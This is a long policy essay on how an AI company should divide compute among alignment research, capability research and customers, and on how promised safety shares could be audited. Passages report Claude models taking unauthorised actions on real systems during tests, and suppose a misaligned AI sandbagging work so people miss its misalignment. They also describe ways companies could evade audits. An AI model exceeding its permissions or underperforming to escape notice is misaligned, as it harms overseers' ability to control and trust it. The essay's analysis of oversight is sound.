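Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. For example, society should spend nothing if spending could remove only a tenth of the baseline risk.

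Even 1 percent of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, more than five times what Anthropic plans to spend on computing in an average year. If Jones is roughly right about what spending can achieve, society should want far more protective work than one company could pay for by redirecting a tenth of its compute. The weak point in this argument is that Jones assumes the effect of spending, because nobody has measured it. Experts could also run out of useful projects long before spending several percent of GDP.

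Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and that the money for safety work comes out of people's consumption. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, describes the task as diverting money from the AI race. Jones's model is close to taking compute from customers, who would give up something they would have used now. But taking compute from capability research would delay AI, and Jones's formula doesn't account for its benefits arriving later.

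### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Delay can also be dangerous. Gan's distinction between state risk and step risk applies to technology as a whole, not just to one company's models. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use it that way, but they call step risk "transition risk" (Goff 2025).

If all risk were state risk, moving faster would make people safer in the long run, because they would spend less time at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second reason in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, so danger may rise with technology and later fall, and growth brings the safer period closer. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

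Transition risk complicates this. *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's point that if an experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if the danger grows more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, going faster increases the total risk.

Suppose society takes T years to get through one stage of technology. State risk adds 0.1 percentage points a year, and haste adds 0.9/T points over the whole stage, so the total risk is 0.1T + 0.9/T points. That is 1 point if the stage takes one year, 0.6 if it takes three, and 1 again if it takes nine. In this example, a moderate pace is safer than a much faster or slower one.

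This is a good objection to slowing everything down for a long time, but a much weaker one to moving resources into alignment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result is about speeding up all technology together, including the kinds that make people safer. A company that shifts engineers from capability to alignment slows one kind of technology and speeds up another. Whether total risk then falls depends on what the alignment work achieves and how dangerous existing models are in the meantime.

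### What delay costs people alive today

Advanced AI might make people richer and help them live longer, and the longer lives are the stronger argument against delay. In slides on an earlier paper, Jones (2025) asks what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer is 33 percent if extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer. It drops to 2 percent or less if extra income loses value faster, as economists often assume, because people who already live well gain more from extra years of life than from buying more things. But if AI also halved death rates, they should accept a risk of about 25 percent even then, because deaths from diseases such as cancer count as much as deaths caused by AI.

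Nick Bostrom's case for haste also rests on saving lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die of something if nothing changes. The 97 percent threshold from his simplest calculation assumes that an extra century of life is worth as much to someone who has already lived ten centuries as to someone who has lived none. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the threshold would still be 83 percent. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait further, presumably because people close to death have the most to lose from it. Bostrom's advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move fast and then pause.

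A rough rule shows what drives the length of the wait. Let p be the chance that launching now would kill everyone. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and a launch would have saved them only if it had gone well. For people alive today, another year's wait is therefore worthwhile if

fall in p over the year > 0.0075 × (1 − p)

Suppose p starts at 20 percent. If safety research halves the remaining risk every year, the best wait is four years, and p is 1.25 percent at launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best wait is ten years, and p is about 7 percent at launch. If it removes only a hundredth, the first year's gain is 0.2 percentage points, less than the 0.6 needed to justify waiting, so people alive today would do best to launch at once.

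More alignment research can thus make a delay worthwhile, if it raises progress from a hundredth a year to a tenth, or shorten the best delay, if it raises progress from a tenth a year to a half. People who worry about those who will die during a delay have as much reason to want fast alignment research as people who worry about extinction, but the two groups disagree about capability research.

The rule leaves out anyone not yet born. If future generations matter so much that present deaths hardly count, the only loss from waiting a year is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. At Carlsmith's figure of about 0.1 percent a year, the 0.0075 in the rule becomes 0.001. If research removes a hundredth of the risk each year, this change alone moves the best choice from launching immediately to waiting almost 80 years.

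Bostrom had planned to analyse that wider view too, but left it out because the paper was already long. Critics object to publishing one half of the analysis without the other. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so a faster cure for ageing might save him, but he fears AI will kill him before he is 65. A commenter on the paper said it assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this stance all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately.

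The reply is fair but incomplete. Most people care about both their living relatives and humanity's survival, so a sensible policy has to give some weight to each. But anyone who uses the paper to oppose a particular delay also has to say how much risk that delay would remove, and how the survivors' gains compare with the interests of people who never agreed to the gamble.

### Which assumption drives each answer

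None of these models was built to divide a company's movable resources, so what each implies for full or partial allocation takes some inference.

| Model | What it favours | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Partial if the rival ignores the shift, close to full if it responds | Whether rivals see and believe the commitment |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A larger safety share under common rules or with fewer firms | The number of competitors |
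| Fudenberg and Koh | Pacing together, when the danger is great enough and both firms can see it kept | How dangerous racing is to the firms themselves |
| Jones | Full, for a pool as small as one company's | How much risk money can remove |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Redirecting effort without a long general slowdown | The danger of standing still |
| Bostrom | Fast capability research, then a short pause | Whose lives count, and how fast safety improves |

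Most of the disagreement is about slowing capability research. Giving alignment research all of a small pool taken from customers would barely affect the race with rivals, would not delay cures that depend on stronger models, and would cost little compared with what Jones thinks society should spend. The main objection is that customers may now be getting something valuable from that pool, including medical research that uses existing models.

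Rivals matter most if the pool comes from capability research. The example company could make the full ten-point shift and stay ahead if its lead were more than two months. With a shorter lead, it would need its rivals to slow down too. They can respond only to a shift they can see, so a company that moves its compute quietly loses speed without the restraint that a public commitment might have won from them.

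## Should some of it go to other protective work instead?

People can lower the risk from AI without making any model better aligned. Engineers can stop thieves from copying a model, biologists can prepare for an engineered virus, and chip designers can build equipment that lets two governments check each other's data centres. So a company that moves ten percent of its compute away from serving customers or capability research still has to decide how much of that compute should go to alignment.

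The last two columns of this table are rough judgements of how much each alternative would take from alignment research and how much it would help if alignment failed.

| Work | Protects against | Competes for the same compute and staff? | If alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Theft by rivals or criminals, and models that copy themselves elsewhere | Yes, for engineers and AI agents | Helps to contain weaker models |
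| Cyber defence for everyone else | Attacks on power grids, hospitals and weapons systems | Yes, for the best coding agents | Leaves a rogue model fewer systems to break into |
| Biological defence | Engineered pandemics | Hardly | Weakens one threat a rogue model could make |
| Verification technology | Races, and cheating on agreements | Somewhat | Helps governments to stop in time |
| Showing governments the risks | Inaction | Only for some senior safety researchers | Very useful if the warning comes early |
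| Tools for collective decisions | Rushed or foolish choices | Somewhat, mostly for existing models | Little use, because the tools run on the same models |
| Brain emulation or enhancement | Having to trust AI's judgement | Enormously | Offers another way forward, but a slow one |

Of the other kinds of protective work, biological defence competes least for chips. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a colleague's plan to detect new pathogens quickly and then mass-produce treatments, protective equipment and clean rooms. Stockpiles take a long time to build, and AI may be able to design pathogens before it can help much with manufacturing. Cotra therefore suggests that some people specialise now in the work that AI will be worst at later. But biological defence needs factories and money, while an AI company mostly has chips and machine-learning engineers and has already committed most of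 its money to compute, so governments and foundations are better placed to pay for it.

Cyber defence competes much more directly with alignment research, because the agents that find and fix flaws in a hospital's software would otherwise run alignment experiments.

Verification technology could also use a lot of AI labour. In the roadmap by Greenblatt and Larsen, agents might design controls built into chips, or methods for proving what a data centre has computed. An AI inspector might read everything at a rival's site but report only whether the rival had complied. One team can try to cheat such a system while another tries to detect the cheating, so people can see whether the system works without relying on the agents' own claims.

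Decision tools are harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest AI forecasters and fact-checkers, as well as AI negotiators that forget any secrets they hear once both sides have a deal. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for a couple of months. Cotra expects AI to be weaker at such work, and adds that a misaligned AI would have a reason to do it badly, since people who reasoned more clearly might notice the misalignment.

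Whole brain emulation means running a working copy of a human mind on a computer. People could then work as fast as AI and wouldn't have to trust it on questions they can't check. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with very low confidence, that it would take three to five years even with powerful AI and perhaps trillions of dollars. They consider it almost hopeless for a company with a lead of a few months.

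### What a full allocation already includes

Protective work counts as supporting work if alignment researchers couldn't do, test or apply their research without it. Securing model weights qualifies, because a thief can retrain an aligned model to behave differently, and because researchers can't safely study a dangerous model that can copy itself onto the internet. Monitoring a company's own agents also qualifies, and a full allocation already includes both.

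Protecting hospitals from hackers, stockpiling masks, building AI forecasters and emulating brains aren't alignment research, however valuable they are, and they compete with it for the same resources. Showing governments the risks is partly alignment research. An experiment that catches a model deceiving its developers counts, but briefing ministers about the result doesn't. Developing verification technology counts as competing work too, although it may lead to more alignment research than it displaces.

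Anthropic's recent transfers fall mostly within a full allocation. Mathur lists the destinations as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Only safeguards are doubtful, because many of them protect against people who misuse an obedient model. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of building an automated method that was at least as good at getting past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It would need such filters even if its models did exactly what every user asked.

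At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it was seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Mathur's transfers came mainly from teams that train and run models, so the two groups probably overlap little. An engineer who has spent years on customer software can probably harden a server within weeks but would take much longer to design a good alignment experiment. If so, these secondments take very little away from alignment research, and a company that sent everyone to alignment would waste some of its staff's skills.

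The summer's incidents show why a company might want both alignment research and other protective work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real systems during tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In three cases, an outside tester's misconfigured environment had let the models reach the internet. In the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute had given the model access on purpose. Better containment would have prevented the first three cases but not the fourth, while a model unwilling to attack other people's systems would have prevented all four. Nobody yet knows how to train such a model reliably, so there is a case for funding containment in the meantime.

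The right mix also depends on how much careful engineering can reduce the risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers can make them very small by making the right choices about training, safeguards and when to hold a model back. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but finds even Anthropic's best standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, much of the security work will protect people from this year's models, and research on aligning far stronger ones should get a larger share of the redirected effort than this year's incidents alone would suggest.

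### Buying time for later research

People may do more for alignment by extending their company's lead than by doing alignment research themselves, because an extra month gives all their colleagues another month to work. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap treats buying time as a priority throughout. A company can buy time by persuading governments to accept the downsides of a delay, by reducing those downsides, or by extending its lead directly. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

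Suppose a company has 100 alignment researchers and a six-month lead, and will use the whole lead for alignment. If all of them do research, they complete 600 researcher-months. If x of them work on buying time instead, and every ten who do so extend the lead by a month, the others complete

(100 − x) × (6 + x/10)

| People buying time | Lead in months | Researcher-months of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
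| 0 | 6 | 600 |
| 10 | 7 | 630 |
| 20 | 8 | 640 |
| 40 | 10 | 600 |
| 60 | 12 | 480 |

The first person to switch to buying time gives up six months of research but provides about 100 colleagues with an extra tenth of a month each, or ten researcher-months in all. Each hour that person spends buying time yields about an hour and 40 minutes of alignment research. The gain shrinks as more people switch, because fewer remain to use the extra time. Even so, a company would get less alignment research by assigning all 100 people to it than by assigning 80 and having the other 20 buy time.

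The result reverses if the lead is too hard to extend. With N researchers and a lead of L months, the first person to switch must extend the lead by more than L/N months, which here is just under two days. If ten people could add only half a month, or had only an even chance of adding a full month, every switch would reduce the expected amount of research. In a team of ten with the same lead, each person who switched would have to add at least 18 days.

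Better AI strengthens the case for buying time because the added months come at the end, when AI is most capable. Suppose AI made each researcher five times as productive during the added time but not before. Ten people who extended the lead by only half a month would then raise the total from 600 researcher-months to the equivalent of 765. But as with any pause, the extra time is wasted if executives use it for capability research or the researchers have run out of useful experiments.

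Some ways of buying time are themselves dangerous. Greenblatt and Larsen's list includes weapons research, which might help a country hold off its rivals but could also arm a misaligned AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that less remains to be discovered later and progress is slower during its fastest period. But nobody knows how much progress would trigger that period, so speeding up now could easily start it early and cancel out the time gained.

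The argument for gaining time applies only to activities that slow rivals down or let the leader wait longer. A company might claim that ordinary capability research also gains time because it widens the gap with rivals, but that research brings dangerous models closer too.

### Challenges beyond alignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the future depends on more than alignment. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and its abilities grow very rapidly, to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that once AI's research effort matched that of humans, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. Institutions would have to keep up with this pace. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had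 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse foresee problems including new weapons, robot armies loyal to one ruler, AI systems that may deserve rights, and a scramble for resources in space. A natural response is to align a superintelligence first and ask it to deal with the rest, and they agree with this for some problems. For example, AI will soon overtake anyone who searches for new drugs by hand, and they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now.

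Other problems will arrive before a superintelligence can help. A small group might use obedient AI to seize a country, and would then control any later superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI could seize power more easily with help from people who already had power.

Some solutions are available only for a while. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and superintelligence may not speed that up much.

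Success at alignment could make a power grab easier. Dictators need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, whereas AI that reliably did what its operators intended might not refuse. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what a model should do if, say, a president's order conflicts with the constitution. Choosing what to align a model with isn't alignment research as defined here, but it takes so few people and so little compute that leaving it out would free up almost nothing for alignment research.

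Much of the rest of the list needs lawyers, diplomats and philosophers more than chips, so an AI company could support it without taking much from its alignment team. A foundation that mainly pays salaries has a harder choice, because the same grant could pay either a treaty expert or an alignment researcher.

### Does any of it matter if alignment fails?

Critics object, correctly, that a misaligned superintelligence would make the whole list irrelevant. A space treaty, for example, would be useless once humans had lost control of Earth. But it doesn't follow that alignment should get all the effort. Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds, and q the chance that people handle everything else well if it does. The chance of a good future is then p × q, so adding a percentage point to p raises that chance by q points, and adding a point to q raises it by p points.

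Suppose q is 70 percent. Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7 percent with strong international cooperation and 75 percent with hardly any effort, so p is 93 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. A point gained on alignment is worth 0.7 in both cases, while a point gained on the other challenges is worth 0.93 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Pessimists about alignment should therefore discount other work heavily, but not to zero. A point may also take much less effort to gain on a problem that hardly anyone has worked on.

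The formula undervalues cyber and biological defence because it treats p and q as separate. A misaligned AI would find it harder to take over a world with well-defended computers and plenty of protective equipment, so these defences raise p as well. They also protect people from human attackers in the years before superintelligence, when q isn't yet at stake.

Some critics go further and doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence. If they are right, both preparing to share out the resources of space and most research on aligning superintelligence are a waste. These critics want a worldwide halt, and work on verification technology and on evidence that persuades governments would do the most to bring one about.

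## Can a promised share be defined and checked?

Suppose the example company announces that it will give 15 percent of its compute to alignment research and supporting work. A year later, anyone checking the promise will need to know what total the company measured against, which jobs it counted, and how it treated research that made its models both safer and more capable. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the company tripled its safety work or just relabeled some existing projects as safety work.

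### Fifteen percent of what, and when?

The promise has to specify whether the share is of all compute, research compute or spending. It also has to specify which chips count, since a company may leave some idle and sell access to others through a cloud partner that controls them. Short leases cost more per chip, so if the company ran its safety experiments on chips leased that way, safety's share of spending would rise without any increase in its share of computing power.

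The period over which the share is measured also matters. If the company's compute doubles every six months, two thirds of a year's chip-hours fall in the second half. The company could do no safety research until July, give it 22.5 percent of compute from then on, and truthfully report 15 percent for the year. In Gan's model, early safety compute is usually worth the most, so this would be about the least useful way to keep the promise. A monthly minimum would prevent it. A promise of a fixed amount, like OpenAI's 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, needs a schedule for the same reason.

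Someone then has to label which computing jobs are safety research. Anthropic states in its stock-market filing, which Gan quotes, that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its accountants can therefore know the exact compute bill without knowing how much of it paid for safety research. Anthropic used best-effort labels covering a single week to estimate that safety received 6 percent of research compute.

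A company could keep better records by requiring researchers to label each job before it starts. But once safety research has its own reserve of chips, researchers who are short of compute have a reason to label their projects as safety research, so an auditor still has to look at what the jobs do.

### Alignment research that makes models more useful

Many jobs have no obviously correct label. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, partly because the company knows much more about its own work and partly because many cases are ambiguous.

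Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers developed the method to teach AI goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of its language model GPT-3 (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). Evaluators preferred that version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used the method in training ChatGPT.

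A later example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It was meant to help human trainers supervise models whose errors they would otherwise miss, a central problem in alignment. On naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred its criticisms to human ones 63 percent of the time. Software companies pay for good code review, so this work is also a step towards a product.

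Soni reported that Anthropic counts work as capability work if it serves safety and capability equally. That choice can greatly change the share a company reports. Suppose 6 percent of a company's research compute goes to work that only makes models safer, and another 6 percent goes to evenly mixed work. The company could report 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 9 percent if it split the mixed work, or 12 percent if it counted all of it as safety.

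Anthropic's rule makes it harder to inflate the figure, which is a good reason to prefer it for a public promise. But under this rule, a manager who has to reach a safety minimum gets no credit for methods that make models both safer and more useful, even though rivals are more likely to adopt those than methods that only add expense.

### Gan's test of 13 technologies

When Gan's regulator sets the shares before knowing how safety research works, those shares have to keep customers' losses and delays within the limits however the research turns out to work.

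Gan considers 13 possibilities, or "technologies", including a baseline. In some, safety research is more or less productive than in the baseline, or its productivity triples as AI improves. In others, early discoveries protect less well against stronger models, safety research benefits from the growing number of chips, or danger continues after the takeoff period. Three include spillover, the capability gains that safety research produces as a side effect. In these, a point of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a point of capability compute.

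Gan searched 11,804 combinations of shares for the safest one. For each combination and technology, Gan measured the gap between the chance of catastrophe and the lowest chance a regulator could have achieved knowing the technology. The safest combination is the one whose largest gap across technologies is smallest.

For the ten technologies without spillover, the gap is at most 0.28 percentage points at every service budget Gan tried. With spillover, the largest gap at the main budget of 11.5 percent is 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute freed when the takeoff period ends, and 4.9 points if they can use none of it.

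The table shows some results for the first of those cases. The fixed shares are 50 percent for capability research, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers.

| Technology | Risk at full speed | Risk with the fixed shares | Lowest risk if the regulator knew the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Baseline with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Safety research benefits from more chips | 59.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% |
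| The same, with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| Weak research, early discoveries that lose value, and spillover | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.8% |

In the baseline, spillover raises the risk under the fixed shares only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Most of the gap is a missed opportunity to move more compute into safety. When safety compute also improves the models, customers get better models sooner and lose less from a given shift, so a regulator who knew this could shift more compute within the same limits. Without that knowledge, the regulator has to choose shares that customers could bear even if there were no spillover.

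The contrast remains when Gan changes other assumptions, such as the length of the takeoff period. The gap without spillover never exceeds 1.13 points, while the loss from spillover is between 7.2 and 10.7 points. These results cover only constant shares in one mathematical model, and nobody has measured spillover at a real company.

### What should auditors measure?

An auditor needs to check whether spillover exists, as well as whether 14.5 percent of compute went to safety. Gan finds that learning whether spillover exists would remove the whole 5.9-point gap, but learning whether safety research is weak would remove none of it. Learning that the research is weak wouldn't change which shares to choose, though its weakness would matter greatly to the public, because almost no choice of shares lowers the risk in the table's bottom row.

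Gan assumes that the regulator gets this knowledge without effort or error, but real auditors would have to work for it. They could train two copies of a model, one with the safety team's method and one without, and compare how well the copies write code or prove theorems. This test would detect gains from a finished method, but not gains from an idea that a capability researcher hears from a colleague and uses six months later.

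Spillover matters more when a rule leaves little compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project's minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety leave only 5 percent. The spillover that the project assumes, which is the same ratio of one fifth that Gan uses, would double the effective capability compute. Gan's formula for progress gives the company's speed as a percentage of its speed before the change, for the same models and the same amount of total compute:

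| Capability gain from a point of safety compute, relative to a point of capability compute | Speed after the example company moves 10 points from capability to safety | Speed under the 70 and 25 percent minimums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 32% |
| A fifth | 92% | 44% |
| Half | 95% | 58% |
| The same | 100% | 74% |

In the last row, the company's "safety research" is mislabeled capability research. A company that wanted to keep racing could get close to the same result without mislabeling anything, by choosing only the safety projects that most improve capability. Under a strict minimum, auditors therefore have to check which safety projects a company picks as well as how much compute they get.

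### Proposed minimums and signed commitments

The one-third proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues appeared in *Science* in 2024, before AI agents did much of the research. It sets a share of research and development budgets, so companies could meet it with very different shares of compute. A company that spends 80 percent of its research budget on compute and the rest on people could reach one third by giving safety 42 percent of the compute and none of the people, or 17 percent of the compute and all of the people.

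The AI Futures Project published its minimum shares in August 2026, in proposals for US regulation that came a few weeks after its *AI 2040* scenario. Both are shares of all compute. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if companies used all of it for capability research, and rise to around 25 percent once the rules worked. For immediate trials, the project recommends a minimum of 5 to 20 percent for safety. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to AI safety nonprofits.

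Anthropic's September proposal sets no minimum share for safety, so a company could report 1 percent every month and fully comply. Anthropic wants companies to publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the oversight measures include how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often it flags an agent's behaviour. Publishing these alongside the compute figures would help outsiders notice a company that gave safety more compute while its oversight got worse.

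The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is weaker still on this point. As Gan describes it, the accord commits six AI and chip companies to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company's staff check its controls, outside auditors review them, and a board committee supervises the process. The accord sets no share of compute for safety research and doesn't address whether such compute should come from serving customers or from capability research.

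| | Minimum for safety | Share of what | What an auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third proposal, 2024 | One third | Research and development budgets | Whether spending counts as safety or ethical use |
| Minimum shares, August 2026 | About 5%, rising to 25% | All compute | Whether the company published the work |
| Anthropic's measures, September 2026 | None | Research compute | Whether the labels are right |
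| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Not applicable | Whether the company's controls work |

### Publishing the research instead of judging it

Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on the safety share, and all the code except for approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's design. If it used the share for capability research, it would pay the full cost of the compute and give the benefits to its competitors. Auditors would have full access to the underlying records and would mainly check that the company had published the work.

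This rule is clever because it changes a company's incentives, so it depends less on catching violations. It works best on the leading company, whose discoveries are worth most to others. A company that is behind might lose little by publishing capability research, especially if it badly needed the result itself.

The rule could also make the safety research worse. The AI Futures Project recognises that a company may keep its production code and newest algorithms out of safety experiments if it has to publish them, so the results may not apply to the models that matter. Safety researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases, but the auditors would have to make sure that the researchers still disclosed any capability progress. Having to publish might also deter a company from running experiments that could embarrass it, such as tests of whether its best-selling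 model lies.

According to the project, a more conventional rule is a serious alternative. Auditors would verify that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability discoveries in its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum. This rule fits Gan's results better because it measures spillover directly, but it relies on the auditors' judgement in just the cases where experts disagree.

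The international deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further. Under "total research transparency", outsiders can see or run roughly anything that an AI company's researchers can, apart from a few protected things such as model weights and customer data. An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says checking whether companies follow a rule would then be almost trivial. Researchers at rival companies could point out violations as they happened, and nobody would have to write a rule for every borderline case in advance.

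But the evaluator thinks this would be very hard to achieve. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The evaluator expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

### What can embedded evaluators verify?

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. With that access, evaluators could compare job labels with the code, ask researchers what an experiment was for, and see whether its results went to the team training the next model.

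Evaluators could check a company's claimed safety compute by reading a sample of the jobs. Suppose the company has mislabelled a tenth of that compute. If evaluators pick 30 jobs at random, with each job's chance of being picked proportional to the compute it used, they have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one mislabelled job. If the company has mislabelled only a twentieth, the chance is 79 percent. Large-scale cheating is therefore hard to hide from anyone who can sample freely. Sampling doesn't help with ambiguous jobs, where two honest evaluators might read the same code and choose different labels.

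Evaluators without such access have to ask the company. The METR evaluator describes sending several companies a questionnaire to prepare a report on their risks. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints. A compute audit run this way would mostly find mislabelling that the company already knew about and was willing to admit.

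Even with good access, evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data and let METR interview Anthropic researchers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

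Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially harmful and show other developers how to go faster.

That concern is reasonable, and it would apply to a compute audit too. The best evidence that a job was safety research is its code and results, which may reveal how the company trains its models. Evaluators could perhaps publish the total, the share, the number of jobs they sampled and the number they relabelled, without describing any job. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement, but it could compare companies and track changes from month to month.

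### What can chip monitoring verify?

Evaluators can get some of the facts they need from hardware instead of company records. Gan cites research finding that outsiders can detect and count compute, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules about large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. This would be enough to check total compute and estimate how much went to training.

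Monitoring the calculations that chips perform would not be enough to separate safety research from capability research. Two teams could each spend a week training a copy of the same coding model with reinforcement learning, one rewarding it for admitting that its program failed and the other for writing programs that pass more tests. The chips would do almost the same calculations in both cases, and only someone who read the reward code could tell which team was doing alignment research.

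Chip monitoring is better suited to enforcing a minimum share of compute for serving customers. If a company has to use 70 percent of its compute to serve them, at most 30 percent is left for research of any kind, and nobody has to define safety to enforce that limit. But the AI Futures Project points out that an outside firm could pay to run the company's models, use them to generate training data, and send the data back. To anyone monitoring the chips, this would look like ordinary customer use. The project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and auditors would have to check compliance.

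The project thinks embedded auditors backed by government penalties should be enough within one country. Software could also produce proofs of what a data centre has run that a company would find hard to fake without tampering with its own machines. Governments that distrust each other would need more robust equipment, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips.

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Under the *AI 2040* plan, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would address this by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, locating all existing ones, and putting all of them in data centres that both sides audit. New chips would be fairly easy to track because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, but finding those already sold would probably be harder.

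A company could evade a strict limit on capability research by hiding a small share of its chips. Suppose it has a million chips, declares 900,000 and divides those as the AI Futures Project suggests, with 5 percent, or 45,000 chips, in capability research. If it also uses the hidden 100,000 for capability research, it has 145,000 chips on that work, more than three times as many as it reports, even though every percentage it publishes about its declared chips is correct.
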